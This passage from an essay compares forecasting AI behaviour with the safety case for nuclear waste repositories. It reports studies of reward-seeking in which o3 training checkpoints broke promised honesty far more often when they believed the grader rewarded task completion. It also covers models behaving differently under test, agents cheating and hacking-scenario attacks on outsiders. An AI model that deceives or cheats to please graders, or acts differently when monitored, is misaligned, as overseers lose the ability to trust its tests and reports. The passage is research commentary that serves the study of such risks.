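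*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about the grader. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same work and compared their behaviour. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve it or treat it as a test.

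The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because in early trials, when documents described only one party's preference, the models often treated it as shared by everyone else. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

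They then applied it to two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that was meant only to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| What the model had learned | Promise broken, earlier stage | Promise broken, later stage |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
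| The grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |

The second row shows that the later model's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. The odds of a broken promise differed between the two beliefs by a factor of about two at the earlier stage and nearly 70 at the later one. A tester who saw only the first row would conclude that further training had made the model more honest.

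The researchers found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, models from later in training followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with that of users or of OpenAI's leadership. When the documents gave conflicting preferences for two other parties, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

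The study tested unreleased intermediate versions, almost entirely on programming tasks. Safety training might have reduced the effect, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would always remove it, because a model that correctly guesses what safety training rewards will also score well in that training. Soares worries about situations with no grader, where a model that tries to please its grader has no clear guide to good behaviour. The study gives his side its first measured example of good behaviour becoming more conditional as training continued. It also supports the other side, because the researchers detected the change early, without waiting for a disaster.

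### Which habits training spreads

Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow because guessing what a grader rewards helps on many kinds of task. Other researchers are trying to work out when training spreads such habits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation that George Price devised in 1970 to describe how gene frequencies change under natural selection. The simplest form, applied to training, is

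change in a trait's share = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to get higher rewards than answers without it, even if the grader is not looking for the trait. For example, suppose 10% of a model's answers contain a guess about how someone will score them, and these answers average 0.6 points while the rest average 0.5. If each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, answers with such a guess make up 11.8% of the total after one round and about 81% after 20. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the example shows how a small, unintended advantage can make a trait common over many rounds.

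In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues propose a more general framework and test it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare when training starts, enough variety in the tasks can make it dominant by the end.

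For example, suppose a model goes through 100 rounds of training. At the start, for every 1,000 ordinary attempts, it makes about one using a trick that works on only one kind of task and about one using a general habit of guessing what the grader wants. Relative to ordinary attempts, the trick becomes 20% more common in each round that uses its kind of task, while the habit becomes 10% more common in every round. If all 100 rounds use that kind of task, the trick takes over almost completely. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, every trick grows for only ten rounds and remains rare, while the habit reaches 93% of attempts.

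This matters because developers normally respond to a bad habit by making the training more varied, so that the habit is no longer rewarded. That works for tricks tied to one kind of task, but it may encourage models to look for whatever the grader rewards. If the prediction is right, later models with broader training could do this more, even if every developer tries to improve them.

Good traits can spread too. OpenAI's Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and found broad improvements on alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, a replication, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) got similar results with a small open model from OpenAI. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training and persisted when prompts pushed the model to play a bad character. But the results were much weaker with two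 other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

These theories are more useful for predicting later models than a clean record or an analogy with evolution. Researchers can use them to work out which measurable features of training should make a trait spread, and can test those predictions with few resources. At Room D, tests of how salt creeps at low stress did more to correct the forecast than years of fitting the model to the tunnel. Research on training is at a much earlier stage, and nobody knows whether the same few pressures will dominate in far more capable models.

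### The same model in a new setting

A model's behaviour can also change in a new setting, even without further training. Højmark and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary chats but think about graders when a task resembles its training. They therefore limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

A team of agents is another new setting. If each of 256 agents has an independent 1% chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one cheats is 92%. Tests of single agents would not show whether the others would then copy the cheater.

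A developer who plans to sell teams of agents can test whole teams before release. But no one can test in advance how AI will behave in a setting that people have not thought of or cannot imitate convincingly.

### Predicting one model from another

The most convincing evidence that good behaviour carries over would be a forecast of a more capable model's behaviour, made from weaker models and checked afterwards. A few published results come close. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Yuchen and colleagues (2026) used a short early part of a training run to extrapolate how a model's parameters would change over the rest of the run. The extrapolated models kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance, and the pattern held for 13 models and ten training algorithms. But this result concerns how well a model reasons, not whether it behaves well,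 and the extrapolation starts from an early stage of the same model, not from a separate, weaker model.

GPT-5.2 was a good guide to common misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's chats, and it was hard to improve on the simple assumption that the two models would behave alike. The same assumption would have failed badly for attacks on outsiders in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking scenarios. These attacks became far more common from Claude Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then almost disappeared in Mythos 5.1. Extending the trend from the first two models would also have given a poor prediction for the third.

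Chat behaviour probably carried over better because the conversations changed little and the developer had measured and trained for it many times. The hacking scenarios were unusual, and success in them depended on abilities that were growing quickly. The failures Soares has in mind would be more like the hacking cases.

Developers could collect much better evidence on whether good behaviour carries over to more capable AI. Before training a new model, they could publish predictions, based only on earlier models, of how often it will cheat, deceive or exceed its permissions, and then report the results. Even a long series of accurate predictions would not establish how a model will behave once a takeover becomes possible, but repeated failures would show that predicting behaviour from one model to the next is already unreliable.

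Such forecasts must also allow for changes in the pace of progress. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. If it became four times as fast, three months between models would cover as much progress as a year did before. A developer who kept to her usual release schedule would then be making much larger jumps in capability between models than the ones that had gone well.

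### Point by point with a repository

| | Repository | Advanced AI | Which has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governs behaviour | Physical laws that do not change | Parameters that each round of training changes | Repository |
| Reaction to monitoring | None | A model may behave differently in a test | Repository |
| Distance to the horizon | A known number of years | No agreed scale, and a pace that may change | Repository |
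| Source of the danger | Becomes less radioactive | Becomes more capable | Repository |
| Repeating a test | Takes years or decades | Takes minutes to days | AI |
| Checking a long-range forecast | Not in anyone's lifetime | Partly, with each new model | AI |
| Correcting a mistake | Hard after burial, not planned after sealing | Retraining or withdrawal, while people keep control | AI, up to a point |

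The repository's greatest advantage is that the physical laws governing it do not change, although engineers can still choose the wrong law to model it. The salt at WIPP always crept in the same way, but the early models described it incorrectly. When researchers later measured creep at low stress, the result applied to the salt in 1984 and will still apply in the distant future, whereas a finding about one AI model may be out of date by the next release.

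A repository has to last far longer than anyone can watch it. That is a huge extrapolation, but its size is known, and climate researchers can list much of what the site will go through. With AI, nobody can say how many times more capable than today's models a system would have to be before its failures became uncorrectable. However, AI developers may reach that point within years, and they learn something from each model on the way, whereas nobody alive will see whether a canister lasts 100,000 years.

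Speed is the clearest advantage of AI testing. SKB ran test parcels at Äspö for twenty years and could not rerun them when critics asked why the hot pipes had corroded more. Anthropic could run one simulation 150 times and replay real incidents with other models. Højmark and colleagues went back to an earlier stage of a training run and changed a single belief, whereas corrosion researchers cannot return a canister to an earlier state. But while testers can quickly rerun existing models in any situation they are able to build, they cannot test a model with abilities that nobody has yet trained.

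Researchers can also calculate a limit on the harm a repository could do. Even if every canister in the Swedish repository had failed at closure, the calculated dose would stay close to the dose from natural background radiation, because the amount of waste is fixed and the clay and rock would remain. There is no comparable calculation for an AI more capable than its developers. The harm it could do depends on its abilities, which developers can't yet predict well, and on the access people give it, which they can still decide.
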